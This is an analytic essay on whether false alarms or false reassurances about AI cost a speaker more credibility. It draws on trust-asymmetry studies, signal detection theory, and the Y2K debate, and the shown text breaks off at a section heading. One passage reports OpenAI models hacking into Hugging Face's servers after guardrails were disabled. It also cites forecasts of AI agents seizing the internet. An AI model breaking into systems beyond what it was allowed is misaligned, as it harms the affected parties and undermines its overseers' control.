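# False alarms and false reassurances about AI: which costs more credibility?

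## What are a false alarm and a false reassurance about AI?

A false alarm about artificial intelligence (AI) is a warning of a danger that turns out not to exist. A false reassurance is a claim, later contradicted by events, that an AI system is safe, fixed or under control. Either error can damage the speaker's credibility, though perhaps not equally. People mostly associate false alarms with advocates (people and groups outside the AI companies who publicly warn about AI) and false reassurances with developers (the companies that build or deploy AI systems, and those who speak for them).

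The comparison matters because a warning helps only if someone believes it and acts on it. Few people can inspect an AI system themselves, so most will judge a future warning largely by who gives it. If the people who notice a real danger have already lost credibility by exaggerating risks or giving unfounded reassurance, their warning may have no effect even if it comes in time.

### Four outcomes

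*A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) begins with the example of someone who checks the weather forecast before a Sunday walk because the sky looks doubtful and they may need an umbrella. If the forecaster has to say either "rain" or "dry", there are four possible outcomes.

| | It rains | It stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster says "rain" | Hit | False alarm |
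| Forecaster says "dry" | Miss | All clear |

The terms "false alarm" and "miss" come from signal detection theory, which grew out of experiments where people in a dark room reported whether they had seen a faint light. A miss happens when someone judges that a danger is absent but it is present. Misses overlap with false reassurances, but a developer that finds a fault and tells the public there is none gives a false reassurance without a miss, because it has judged the danger correctly.

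A forecaster's errors depend on two separate qualities, discrimination ability and response bias. Discrimination ability is how well the forecaster tells dangerous situations from safe ones. Response bias is the forecaster's tendency, when unsure, to say "danger" or to say "safe". Suppose three forecasters each cover the same 100 afternoons, 20 of them wet. Each forecaster's hit rate is the share of the 20 wet afternoons for which they predicted rain, and their false-alarm rate is the share of the 80 dry afternoons for which they did. The usual index of discrimination, d′, equals z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve.

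| | Wet afternoons announced (of 20) | Dry afternoons wrongly called wet (of 80) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous forecaster | 18 | 22 | 1.9 |
| Relaxed forecaster | 12 | 4 | 1.9 |
| Skilled forecaster | 18 | 4 | 2.9 |

The nervous and the relaxed forecaster are equally good at telling wet afternoons from dry ones. The nervous one raises five times as many false alarms but misses two wet afternoons instead of eight. Only a forecaster who is better at telling wet from dry, as in the bottom row, can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other.

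Where a source should set its threshold for giving a warning depends on how bad each error is. Getting soaked is worse than carrying an umbrella for nothing, so it makes sense to accept some false alarms about rain. Courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Listeners also guess at a source's bias from its interests. Eiser and White note that a company that profits from a product will look biased towards supporting it. Their experiments suggest that people do not punish the two errors equally.

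A listener can't tell from a single error whether a source is bad at distinguishing danger from safety or just warns on little evidence. To tell, the listener needs a record that includes the source's correct warnings and correct reassurances, and hardly anyone keeps count of the correct reassurances.

### What people mean by "crying wolf"

In Aesop's fable, the shepherd boy is lying when he cries wolf, because he knows there is no wolf. People now also use "crying wolf" for forecasts that have not come true and for overclaims, which describe an incident as worse, or as showing more, than the evidence supports.

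People can overclaim about a real event. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its models had hacked into the servers of the start-up Hugging Face. ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) includes the observation that people had disabled some of the guardrails. Describing the episode as a break-out by a fully guarded product would therefore be an overclaim, though it would also be wrong to call it invented.

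Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, mixes these meanings. The article, on the website of the campaign group Pull the Plug, attacks AI executives and researchers for predicting mass job losses, loss of control and human extinction, and says none of this has happened. It also cites Bill Gates's 2004 prediction that spam would be gone in two years. Jones suggests a motive, "criti-hype", in which companies advertise the power of their products by calling them dangerous. The article therefore combines forecasts that are still open, a forecast that expired long ago and a charge of insincerity. Proof of one would not establish the others, so Gates's mistake about spam doesn't show whether an AI researcher in 2026 is sincere.

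A listener should draw different conclusions from a wrong forecast, an overclaim and a lie. A forecaster who turns out wrong may be poor at telling real dangers from false ones. Someone who overclaims has stretched evidence that others can check today. A liar would have sounded the alarm whether or not there was a danger, so the alarm carried no information.

Reassurances fall into much the same categories. "This model will not help anyone build a weapon" is a forecast of safety, and only later events can show that it was wrong. "We have fixed the fault" is a factual claim that is already true or false when the company makes it, so an outsider with access could test it right away. "We will not release a model until outsiders have examined it" is a promise, which the company makes true or false by what it does later. A company can therefore break a promise and lose credibility even if no accident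 happens.

### Why it is hard to call an alarm false

A flat statement that something is safe is easier to disprove than a warning that it is dangerous, because one accident contradicts the statement but a year without accidents doesn't contradict the warning. This gives people who warn some protection from being proved wrong that people who reassure lack, and much of that protection is legitimate.

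Some warnings cannot be judged yet because the date they forecast has not passed. According to ABC News, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the developer Anthropic, warned on 12 September 2026 that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more time into safeguards. The earliest date in that forecast is March 2027, so in December 2026 nobody can call it a false alarm or a correct warning.

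A forecast may still be hard to judge after its deadline has passed. In early 2025, Amodei predicted that AI would write up to 90% of software code within six to nine months. Fortune (2026) found this largely true of Anthropic itself. Whether the forecast was correct depends on whose code Amodei meant.

Other warnings give a low probability. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on keeping AI systems to human intentions, called current risks low but saw a 10% chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years without proper safeguards. Even if that figure is exactly right, people will most likely still be alive in 2036 and wondering why anyone worried. We can check a rain forecaster's probabilities, because if they say "10%" on a thousand days, it should rain on about a hundred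 of them. We can't check Hubinger's figure this way, because the decade happens only once. And if AI did kill everyone, no one would be left to confirm the warning, so for anyone alive it can only be pending or unfulfilled.

People also tend to drop hedges when they repeat a claim. Maxwell's headline omits the condition about safeguards, as does McGreevy's (2026), *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. A reader who saw only the headlines may later hold Hubinger to a stronger claim than the one Hubinger made.

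People can easily avoid raising a false alarm by warning without a date or a number. In an essay on the risks of Anthropic's recent models, Amodei wrote that biological risks "may soon follow" the cyber risks already visible. No outcome could make that warning a false alarm, but it also gives listeners little to plan by, and Amodei would get little credit if it came true.

The remaining difficulty is that precautions may have prevented the harm. *False Alarms and Near Misses*, Mackie's briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, defines a false alarm as an event that does not occur after a warning. By that definition, every successful evacuation drill for a dam that then held would count as a false alarm. But Mackie also grants that fire insurance is not a mistake just because the house doesn't burn down. The test is whether the danger itself was absent or only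 the harm, and people often can't tell which. Mackie reports that the public confuses false alarms with near misses, which are events that came without warning and could have done harm but did not.

### The Year 2000 problem

The Year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, is the standard example of an alarm followed by precautions and then by little disruption. For decades programmers had saved storage by writing years with two digits, so many computers would read 00 as 1900. During the 1990s people feared losing power, water and bank records at midnight on 31 December 1999. The US Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem estimated in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000) that the United States had spent about $100 billion on repairs. It reported hundreds of faults after the date, none of them seriously disruptive, and judged the money well spent.

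In *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, Thomas (2017) argues that the repairs worked. Thomas had led Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche and so had a stake in the answer, but the evidence includes tests that anyone can follow. In 1997 Chrysler set the clocks at one assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting people in or out. In 1998 a Swedish utility set a reactor's computers to 1 January 2000, and the reactor shut down. Some faults remained after the repairs. A laboratory program in nine British hospitals got mothers' dates of birth wrong, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect results from screening for Down's syndrome.

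In *The Y2K scare* (2005), the economist Quiggin, who had doubted the danger in print before 2000, looks instead at the places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and many small firms and schools made no repairs. Italy and these firms and schools had few or no problems. Quiggin concludes that most of the money spent on Y2K was wasted and that organisations could have repaired most systems as they failed.

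This is the right kind of comparison to make, but it is weaker than it looks. Thomas replies that countries that started late benefited from other people's work, because suppliers had already corrected their software and automated tools had cut the price of repairs from a dollar or two per line of code to a few pennies. Italy also took some action. Thomas quotes figures that put its 1999 spending at about $97 per telephone line, against $195 in the United States. Quiggin makes the fair reply that if starting late made repairs so cheap, Australia should have waited too.

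The dispute is easier to resolve if we treat Y2K as two warnings. The danger to old commercial data systems seems to have been real, and programmers removed it. Early projections greatly overstated the danger to embedded chips, the small processors inside lifts, pumps and factory equipment. They had 2–3% of these chips failing, but the Senate committee reported that by the last quarter of 1999, analysis of tests pointed to 0.001%. Thomas concedes that people exaggerated the threat, some to sell equipment and some to get attention for necessary repairs. On this reading, the Y2K warning identified a real danger but exaggerated its extent. Nobody can be sure by how much, because companies had no reason to report faults they had fixed.

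People judging whether Y2K was a false alarm at least had a fixed date, a fault that engineers understood, and countries to compare that had prepared to different degrees. Most alarms about advanced AI have none of these, so it will probably be harder to settle whether they were false.

The lack of a verdict about Y2K protected neither side's reputation, so a source can evidently lose credibility for an error it may not have made. Quiggin had reasoned that people who urged repairs risked little, since they could always credit a quiet New Year to the repairs. Yet according to Slate, nearly everyone who had worried about the bug "slouched away in shame afterward". The sceptics fared no better, and in *Y2K*, a later look back, Quiggin describes their reward as "vindication, but no credit".

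### What a source can lose

Credibility cost here means the loss of belief, access, money or legal standing that follows a source's error. The four can move separately.

Belief is the public's readiness to accept what the source tells them. Eiser and White distinguish baseline trust, which is how much people trust a source in general before any new event, from marginal trust, which is the change after a new event. A survey showing that people trust doctors more than companies measures the baseline. The credibility a source loses through a false alarm or a false reassurance is a marginal change. The baseline limits how large that loss can be, since a company that few people trusted to begin with can't fall far in a poll, however badly it errs.

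A source has access when officials take its calls and journalists report its views. Access does not always depend on whether people believe the source. Jones complains that reporters repeat developers' extinction percentages without asking for evidence, even as the public grows suspicious of them. Quiggin says that before 2000, sceptics with sound arguments struggled to get coverage, while officials and people predicting collapse got plenty.

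Money comes from donations and grants for an advocate, and from customers and investors for a developer. Legal standing covers lawsuits, fines and the loss of permission to operate, which a false reassurance seems more likely to bring than a false alarm. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, reminded companies that its anti-fraud rules covered their Y2K disclosures, and it took action against brokers who failed to report how ready they were. Quiggin found no comparable reckoning, in court or elsewhere, for those who had urged too much spending.

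Developers also raise alarms and advocates sometimes reassure, so none of these losses falls on one role alone. Amodei and Hubinger, for example, both work for a developer. Critics see such warnings as a sales pitch, a distraction from present harms or a bid for rules that would shut out rivals. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) sets out these readings and rejects them. Jones, on a campaign's website, plays down extinction while warning of copyright theft, biased systems and rogue AI that builds bioweapons. Anyone who compares the two errors therefore has to separate the speaker's role from the message. Otherwise, a finding that false reassurances damage credibility more might only mean that people dislike companies.

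## Is trust lost faster than it is built?

Psychologists use the term "trust asymmetry" for the idea that bad news about a source lowers trust more than good news raises it. If this holds for people who speak about AI, one exposed error could undo the trust gained from several correct judgements. The first evidence came from a questionnaire about a nuclear power plant. Later studies found the effect strong for some industries and some kinds of news, and weak or absent for others.

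### A questionnaire about a nuclear plant

Slovic (1993) reported a survey in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* in which participants read 45 news items about how a nuclear plant was run. Some items reflected well on the managers (the plant keeps good records) and others reflected badly on them (its record keeping is poor). For each item, participants said whether it would raise or lower their trust in the managers, and by how much. According to the data record, *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992* (1998), the plant was fictitious and participants rated each event as though it were the only one.

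Slovic published only the share of participants who gave the most extreme answers, which could make a modest difference look large. Eiser and White therefore reanalysed all 103 participants' answers, on a scale from −7 to +7. The average was −4.73 for bad news and +3.07 for good news. The asymmetry remained, with a typical bad item moving trust about one and a half times as far as a typical good one.

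The averages hide a wide spread.

| | Among the largest effects | Among the smallest effects |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | A local board has the authority to close the plant; managers respond to any sign of problems | The plant gives to local charities; it operates according to regulations |
| Bad news | Someone falsified records; employees were drunk on the job | The plant does not give to local charities; managers controlled a serious accident |

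Several of the most damaging items involve dishonesty, including the falsified records, a cover-up at the plant and an official who lied to the government. A serious accident that the managers brought under control reduced trust much less. An accident at a plant in another state also lowered trust in these managers, although they had nothing to do with it. A year without problems raised trust in them only a little.

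The size of the gap depends partly on which items Slovic put on the list, because good and bad news can't be measured on a common scale. For example, nobody can say which good deed would be equal in size to falsifying safety records. Writing items as opposites helps only a little, since people already expect a plant to keep good records.

Still, studies using other materials have found that bad information has more effect than good. Conchie and Burns, in *Trust and risk communication in high-risk organizations*, surveyed 393 student nurses and found that open communication about risks at work raised trust less than a lack of openness lowered it. Humphrey, Kogan and colleagues (2024) looked at investment decisions instead of stated trust. In their experiment, a company's social and environmental harms changed investments three times as much as its social and environmental benefits did.

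### Why bad news might weigh more

Slovic gave four reasons for the asymmetry. Bad events are easier to notice because they tend to be definite incidents, such as an accident or a lie, while good events are often indistinct. It is unclear, for example, how many good events a day of safe operation at a plant represents. People also give bad events more weight than good ones, and they find sources of bad news more credible than sources of good news. Finally, distrust reinforces itself, because people who distrust someone avoid the contact that might change their minds and interpret later events in light of their distrust.

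The questionnaire mainly tests the second reason. Participants saw every item displayed equally prominently and took it as fact, so their answers did not depend on how visible an event would have been or who would have reported it. In real life, those two factors could make the asymmetry larger.

The number of good and bad events also matters. If the ratings added up, managers would need about three good items to make up for two bad ones, and competent managers have far more good days than bad. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) describes a simulation in which each failure by a robot counted 1.5 times as much as a success. A robot that was 90% reliable still lost only 13% as much trust as it gained. But the simulated teammates registered every success. A company gets no such credit for a day when its AI system works safely, so Slovic's first reason may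 matter more in practice than the second.

Giving extra weight to bad news may be reasonable. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* suggests that it can follow from what people expect. Someone who trusts an adviser expects advice close to the truth, so a single wild error contradicts that expectation. But someone who distrusts the adviser expects erratic advice, which is sometimes right, so one success is consistent with what they expected.

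On this account, the asymmetry should reverse when success is the more surprising outcome, and *Learning to Trust* (2026) reports such a reversal. Participants received advice from AI systems that stated their confidence, and the study estimated how strongly each outcome changed participants' general trust in the system. When the AI was overconfident, the estimate was 0.46 after an error and 0.29 after a correct answer. When it was underconfident, the estimate was 0.14 after an error and 0.51 after a correct answer.

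If people judge human speakers in the same way, a developer who flatly states that a model is safe and an advocate who flatly predicts a catastrophe both risk losing a lot of trust. Someone who hedges would gain more trust by being right than they would lose by being wrong. This is a large extrapolation from the experiment, because participants soon learned whether each answer was correct, while most people who hear a warning about advanced AI do not.

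### What people already think of the source

Slovic's participants were judging an industry that many people disliked, so their answers have two possible explanations. People may give more weight to bad news whatever they think of the source (negativity bias), or they may more readily accept news that fits what they already believe (confirmatory bias). Both biases produce the same average answer when most people dislike the industry, so we can't tell from the average which one was at work.

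In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) tried to separate the tendency to give bad news more weight from the tendency to interpret news to fit existing views. They surveyed 396 people about genetically modified food in Britain, where opinion leaned against it. Overall, bad events again affected trust more than good ones. But people with clear views for or against the food interpreted events to fit those views. People in the middle gave more weight to bad news even though they had no strong view to confirm. So both biases seem to be at work, in different people.

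Prior distrust also affects how people take good news. *New Information and Social Trust* (Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues, 2002) reports two surveys, one about the nuclear industry and one about the food industry. People who distrusted the industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news. In the nuclear survey, distrustful people also rated good news as less positive than trusting people did, and found bad news more informative than good news.

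The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 provided a test with a real event. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed the same people shortly before and after the accident about nuclear power, including an existing plant about 16 km away. According to Eiser and White, opposition to nuclear power rose only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes predicted their later ones very well. The survey measured attitudes to a technology, which may be steadier than trust in a particular company. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that one disaster destroys all of an industry's goodwill.

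Prior attitudes may also partly explain Slovic's third reason, that bearers of bad news seem more credible. Eiser and White describe an experiment in which Siegrist and Cvetkovich gave people messages saying that a food colouring was either safe or harmful. On average, people trusted the messages that said it was harmful more. White and other colleagues later found that bad news about colourings had the larger effect only among people who already disliked them. For vitamins, which people like, good news had the larger effect. A warning is therefore more believable than a reassurance when listeners already suspect the product, but not in every case.

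*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) reports the clearest reversal. Participants read the same six good and six bad news items, presented as being about either the nuclear industry or the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had more effect for nuclear power, but for pharmaceuticals, good news raised trust more than bad news lowered it.

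The study behind this result was small, and its statistics imply only 36 people in the nuclear comparison. The two industries differ in how dangerous people think they are as well as in how much people like them, so the experiment cannot show which difference matters. The reversal for pharmaceuticals came from news about policies. Bad news about a single event still had more effect than good news, even for drug companies.

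### Single events and standing policies

An event here is something that happens once, such as an accident, while a policy is a standing practice, such as careful selection and training of staff. White and Eiser expected news of policies to affect trust more, because a policy covers more of the managers' behaviour. They sorted Slovic's original items into events and policies, then wrote new items that made the difference clearer. The table gives the average size of the change in trust in nuclear managers, whether trust rose or fell.

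| | Good event | Bad event | Good policy | Bad policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slovic's items (scale up to 7) | 2.50 | 5.10 | 3.64 | 4.35 |
| New items (scale up to 3) | 0.83 | 1.55 | 1.69 | 1.68 |

In both studies, a bad event changed trust about twice as much as a good event did. For policies, the gap was much smaller with Slovic's items and disappeared with the new ones, so most of the asymmetry comes from single events. Slovic's point that good news is often indistinct may explain this. A lie or an accident is a definite incident, whereas a good event is often just a day when nothing went wrong. Good and bad policies are about equally definite.

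The difference may also explain why Eitzinger and Wiedemann (2008) found no asymmetry in *Trust in the Safety of Tourist Destinations*, an online survey of 640 people. Good safety measures at a destination raised trust at least as much as their absence lowered it. Eitzinger and Wiedemann attribute this partly to the kind of risk, since tourists choose where to go, while people who live near a nuclear plant may have no say. But their survey items described whether safety measures were in place, which makes the items more like policies than events. White and Eiser's results suggest that such items would show little or no asymmetry, even for a risk that nobody chose.

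Policies that limit what managers can do seem particularly effective at building trust. A local board with the power to close the plant was the good news near the top of Slovic's list. Poortinga and Pidgeon's participants considered four measures especially important: labels on genetically modified products, public consultation, a test to detect modified ingredients, and legal liability for biotechnology companies. All of these either let outsiders check what a company says or make the company pay if it is wrong.

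This suggests that an AI developer would build more trust by giving outsiders the power to stop a release than by announcing another month without an accident. The questionnaires probably make this look easier than it is, because participants assumed that each policy existed and that managers followed it. In practice, people first have to believe the announcement, and if the developer later breaks the rule, the breach is a definite bad event. Advocates could also adopt policies, such as publishing corrections whenever they have overstated an incident, but none of these studies tested anything similar.

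### Does lost trust come back?

The questionnaires measure how far trust moves, but not how quickly it moves or how long the change lasts. *Trust in Biotechnology Risk Managers* (James and Marks, 2006) uses British surveys to track confidence in the companies, universities and government bodies responsible for biotechnology. The share of respondents who had confidence in them fell from 40% in 1996 to 34% in 1999, after a scientist said on television that modified potatoes had harmed rats and a laboratory study suggested that pollen from modified maize could kill monarch butterflies. By 2002 it had reached 50%, higher than before the scares, even though it had emerged in 2000 that farmers had unknowingly planted unapproved modified seed. If trust were slow to rebuild, confidence should have stayed low for longer.

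James and Marks explain the recovery by people's prior attitudes and their knowledge of science. But the scares had also weakened. Leading scientists rejected the potato findings, field studies did not confirm the danger to butterflies, and news coverage became more favourable after 1999. Trust may have recovered because people came to doubt the accusations, which is easier than forgiving a proven lie. The surveys also don't show whether the public meanwhile lost trust in the people who raised the alarms, which would be the more useful comparison here.

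What people say about their trust can also differ from what they do. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, participants worked with an AI system that made errors for a period. Once the errors stopped, their performance with the system and their self-reported reliance on it returned to earlier levels, but their stated trust did not recover. A developer could therefore keep its customers even if its reputation in opinion polls suffered lasting damage.

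It may also matter whether people suffer from an error themselves or only hear about it. In *Vulnerability or resilience* (Zhu, Yao and Jiang, 2023), students played a game in which they could take a safe ¥10 or let a partner, in fact a computer program, decide how to split ¥30. The partner could split it evenly or leave the student with ¥8. Students' willingness to take the risk again rose by 0.40 points on a nine-point scale after they saw the partner choose the even split, and fell by 1.32 points after they saw it choose the unfair one. This difference was only just statistically significant. In a second study, where students only received a description, good and bad information had about equal effects.

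Most people hear about AI failures from the news, so this evidence suggests that their reactions to good and bad news might differ less than those of customers or patients hurt by a false reassurance. But Slovic's participants also only read descriptions, and they still reacted more strongly to bad news, so the difference between reading about a failure and experiencing it can't be the whole explanation.

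### What this predicts for AI

Trust asymmetry compares good news with bad news about the same source. A false alarm and a false reassurance are both bad news about whoever gave them, so the principle cannot show which is worse. The figures −4.73 and +3.07 therefore do not measure the separate effects of the two errors. To rank the errors, researchers have to compare them directly, as Eiser and White did in separate experiments.

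Nothing in the principle limits it to companies. An advocate should gain some trust by giving a correct warning, and lose more if caught overclaiming. But two of Slovic's reasons favour advocates. Events expose a false reassurance more visibly than a false alarm, and people who already suspect a product believe warnings about it more readily than reassurances.

People seem to be suspicious of AI. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), only 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use it responsibly. Asked about AI's overall effect, 39% said it did more harm than good, 9% said more good than harm, and 52% said equal amounts of both. If those answers are a fair guide to attitudes, the 39% resemble the opponents of genetically modified food, who interpreted events to fit their opposition. The 52% resemble Poortinga and Pidgeon's middle group, who had no strong view but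 still gave more weight to bad news. So we should expect bad news about an AI developer to affect about nine in ten Americans more than good news does.

People who already distrust developers have little trust left to lose when a reassurance proves false. The greater harm would come later, when the developer gives a true reassurance. Cvetkovich and colleagues' results suggest that these people would largely discount it, which makes the lost trust hard to rebuild.

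When an advocate is shown to have overstated a harm, the effect is more complicated, because the news is bad about the advocate but good about AI. Someone who thinks AI is harmful has a reason to excuse the mistake, perhaps by deciding that the advocate got one case wrong but is right in general. Someone in the middle has no such reason and may trust the advocate less. Among the general public, prior attitudes should therefore protect advocates more than developers, mainly because of people who already agree with the advocates.

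The prediction reverses for listeners who think well of AI, possibly including many investors and some officials. They would tend to treat a developer's broken assurance as an exception and an advocate's overclaim as typical. An advocate could therefore exaggerate an incident, keep the public's trust and still lose access to the officials who could act on the next warning. None of these studies covered AI developers or their critics, so this is an inference from their findings on nuclear power, food and medicines.

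## Which costs a source more trust, a false alarm or a missed danger?

Two experiments directly compare how false alarms and missed dangers affect trust. White and Eiser (2006), in *Marginal Trust in Risk Managers*, asked people how single decisions would change their trust in the people managing a hazard. Missed dangers reduced trust far more than false alarms did, and false alarms increased trust when managers openly admitted them.

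### How people judge those who manage risks

White and Eiser suggest that members of the public act as "intuitive detection theorists". Few people know the terms of signal detection theory, but they see how a decision turned out and judge whoever made it on discrimination ability (telling danger from safety) and response bias (leaning towards "danger" or "safe" when unsure). White and Eiser also include how open the person is with the public about what happened, which is not part of the original theory.

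Openness is a separate matter because someone can read the evidence correctly and then misreport it. *Public perception of risk*, a review of the psychology behind such judgements, gives the example of doctors who once withheld bad news to spare their patients distress.

The model makes three predictions about trust after a single decision:

1. Correct decisions (hits and all clears) do more for trust than incorrect ones (false alarms and misses).
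2. Decisions that treat a situation as dangerous (hits and false alarms) do more for trust than decisions that treat it as safe (all clears and misses).
3. Open managers do better than closed ones.

A false alarm and a miss are both errors, so if the source is equally open about each, only the second prediction distinguishes them, and it implies that a false alarm reduces trust less.

### The nuclear-plant experiment

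Eiser and White give the detailed results of the first experiment in their working paper. Participants read about eight events at a nuclear plant (a hit, a miss, a false alarm and an all clear, each in an open and a closed version) and said how each would change their trust in the managers. Slovic had used the same procedure with 45 news items, but some of those described standing policies rather than single events. Judging from the statistics, there were 64 participants.

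In the open false alarm, managers shut down operations and warned residents of an incident "even though it turned out to be only a faulty warning system". In the closed false alarm, the plant evacuated employees and stopped operations because a fire seemed to have broken out, but "since it was only a false alarm, managers did not inform locals". In the open miss, managers admitted in a press statement that they had been wrong to ignore corrosion in a storage tank, which had led to a toxic release.

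| Prediction | Average change in trust | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Open does better than closed | +0.22 against −0.80 | 0.54 |
| "Danger" does better than "safe" | +0.37 against about −0.95 | 0.63 |
| Correct does better than incorrect | −0.19 against −0.39 | 0.04 |

The effect size (partial eta squared) is the share of the variation in answers that a factor accounts for, after excluding variation due to the other factors. Openness and caution had large effects. The difference between correct and incorrect decisions was not statistically significant.

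The figure of −0.95 is a correction. The working paper prints −1.96 for all clears and misses, which can't be right if the other averages are. Each row of the table splits the same eight events into two halves, so the midpoint of its two averages should be the same in every row. It is −0.29 in the first and third rows, but −1.96 would make it about −0.80 in the second. The printed figure is most likely a misprint for −0.96, which would fit after rounding.

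The working paper shows the average for each event only in a chart, but we can calculate some of the differences from its other numbers. Managers who wrongly believed there was a danger (a false alarm) scored about 1.1 points higher than managers who rightly believed there was none (an all clear).

The gap between false alarms and misses was larger still, at more than 1.5 points on a scale charted from −3 to +3. Hits and false alarms together averaged +0.37, and false alarms scored higher than hits in both the open and the closed version, so false alarms must have averaged above +0.37. False alarms and misses together averaged −0.39, so misses must have averaged below −1.15.

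Openness made the most visible difference to trust after a miss. Trust fell heavily only after the closed miss. It fell much less after the open miss, even though that item described a toxic release. Closed hits also lowered trust, so managers who spotted a real danger could still lose trust by keeping quiet about it.

The closed false alarm was the only closed event that did not lower trust. But nobody outside the plant had heard an alarm, so no resident had been frightened or misled. The result therefore doesn't show what happens to trust when a source alarms the public, learns that the alarm was false and says nothing.

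### Why a false alarm might raise trust

White and Eiser explain their results by what an action reveals about the person who takes it. A careless manager can make a correct decision by luck, but is unlikely to shut down a nuclear plant because of a doubtful signal. A shutdown therefore suggests that the manager is careful, even if the signal was faulty.

Unlike a false alarm, a miss involves a real danger, so participants may have been reacting to the toxic release as well as to the source's bad judgement. This would also explain why false alarms did better than hits, since a correct warning still means that something is wrong at the plant. If harm accounts for much of the gap, a false reassurance about a trivial fault might reduce trust in the source very little.

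It probably also helped that the mistake hurt the plant itself. Managers lost production and had to admit a fault in their equipment, while residents suffered a scare. According to *Public perception of risk*, people trust a communicator less if they think the communicator has a stake in persuading them that something is safe or dangerous. People trust a communicator more for disclosing evidence against their own interests, as a plant manager does by announcing a false alarm.

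The item also explained what had gone wrong. *False Alarms and Near Misses* notes that people who understand why a warning was false usually respond to the next one as readily as before, although this does not extend to repeated false alarms.

### False alarms that hurt other people

A false alarm can do far more harm than a needless shutdown. White, Cohrs and Göritz (2007), in *The police officer's terrorist dilemma*, gave 1,153 people scenarios in which an officer had to decide whether to shoot a terrorist suspect, and a false alarm meant shooting an unarmed person. Correct decisions earned more trust in this study. But people also placed more trust in officers who shot than in those who held their fire. The size of this difference depended on how severe the outcome was, such as whether the suspect had a bomb or a knife and whether the police also shot a child.

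Participants' politics also affected their trust. The researchers used a measure of right-wing authoritarianism to identify people who favoured a tough stance on terrorism. Among high scorers, trust was positive even when police mistakenly shot an unarmed suspect. Among low scorers, trust did not fall when police failed to stop a minor attack, even though civilians died. People seem to forgive errors that result from priorities they share.

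Accuracy also mattered in medicine, where either error harms the patient. In White, Cohrs and Göritz (2011), *Dynamics of Trust in Medical Decision Making*, 1,162 members of an internet panel read about hypothetical cancer diagnoses. Overall, correct diagnoses raised trust about as much as incorrect ones lowered it. People who already trusted doctors differed from others in how much sympathy they felt for the doctor, which fits the earlier finding that prior attitudes affect how people react to bad news.

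*The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists' Trust*, a paper about an AI tool that checks pills, summarises research on automated aids as finding that false alarms and misses both lower trust, but that false alarms typically lower it less. In a pharmacy, a false alarm might cause a short interruption, while a miss could mean a patient gets the wrong drug. Given this research, the finding that misses do more damage to trust seems better supported than the finding that an open false alarm raises it. The second finding may depend on who bears the consequences of the alarm.

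### Do the three qualities simply add up?

The nuclear experiment does not establish whether concealment is especially damaging when combined with a miss. *The Intuitive Detection Theorist (IDT) Model of Trust in Hazard Managers* (White and Johnson, 2010) analysed three experiments and four surveys by two research teams. All three qualities mattered, including discrimination ability, and together they explained an average of 43% of the variation in trust. These results were largely consistent across hazards, methods and teams.

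White and Johnson also looked for interactions, where one quality changes the effect of another, but those they found were weak and contradictory. So we should be cautious about any result from the nuclear experiment that depends on a particular combination, such as false alarms doing better than hits.

The ranking of the errors does not depend on interactions. We can check this by starting from the nuclear experiment's overall average of −0.29 and adding or subtracting half of each gap (0.51 for openness, 0.66 for caution and 0.10 for accuracy).

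| Error | Sum of the separate effects | What happened in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Open false alarm | +0.8 | Trust rose |
| Closed false alarm | −0.2 | Trust did not fall |
| Open miss | −0.5 | Trust fell |
| Closed miss | −1.6 | Trust fell heavily |

A secretive source that misses a danger is trusted least simply because it was wrong and incautious as well as secretive. A source that openly raises a false alarm was also wrong, but it has caution and openness in its favour.

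All these figures assume that people find out. A concealed miss doesn't reduce trust while it stays hidden. If admitting a miss lowers trust by 0.54 points and being caught hiding it lowers trust by 1.56, a manager who cared only about trust would do better to hide it unless the chance of being caught was above about 35%. The exact threshold means little outside this experiment, but it shows why sources may still hide misses even when being caught would greatly reduce trust in them.

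It can also take a long time to learn whether a warning or a reassurance was wrong. *Public perception of risk* points out that accidents are rare even in systems with serious flaws, so a dangerous system can have as clean a record as a safe one for a while. Participants in the experiments didn't have to wait, because each item told them what had really happened.

### One doctor's error and trust in doctors

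An error can also reduce trust in people who did not make it. Eiser and White report a later experiment in which participants rated their trust in groups such as nuclear plant managers, doctors and computer support staff, before and after reading about decisions by particular members of these groups. When a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe, trust in that doctor fell considerably. Trust in doctors in general also fell, though by less.

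Eiser and White explain the spillover by arguing that people trust a doctor they don't know because they trust the system that trains and appoints doctors. One doctor's mistake is therefore evidence about the system. The second rating came at the end of the same study, so the result can't show whether the spillover lasts. Their example is a missed danger, so it's unclear whether a false alarm would affect trust in the system in the same way.

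If this carries over to AI, exposing one developer's false reassurance would make people trust other developers less, including careful ones. A developer could then gain from exposing a rival's false reassurance only if the public saw the two companies as different kinds of source. Advocates have no common training or licence, so one advocate's error may do less damage to trust in the others. But listeners who see everyone who warns about AI as one movement might blame them all.

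### What the model predicts for AI

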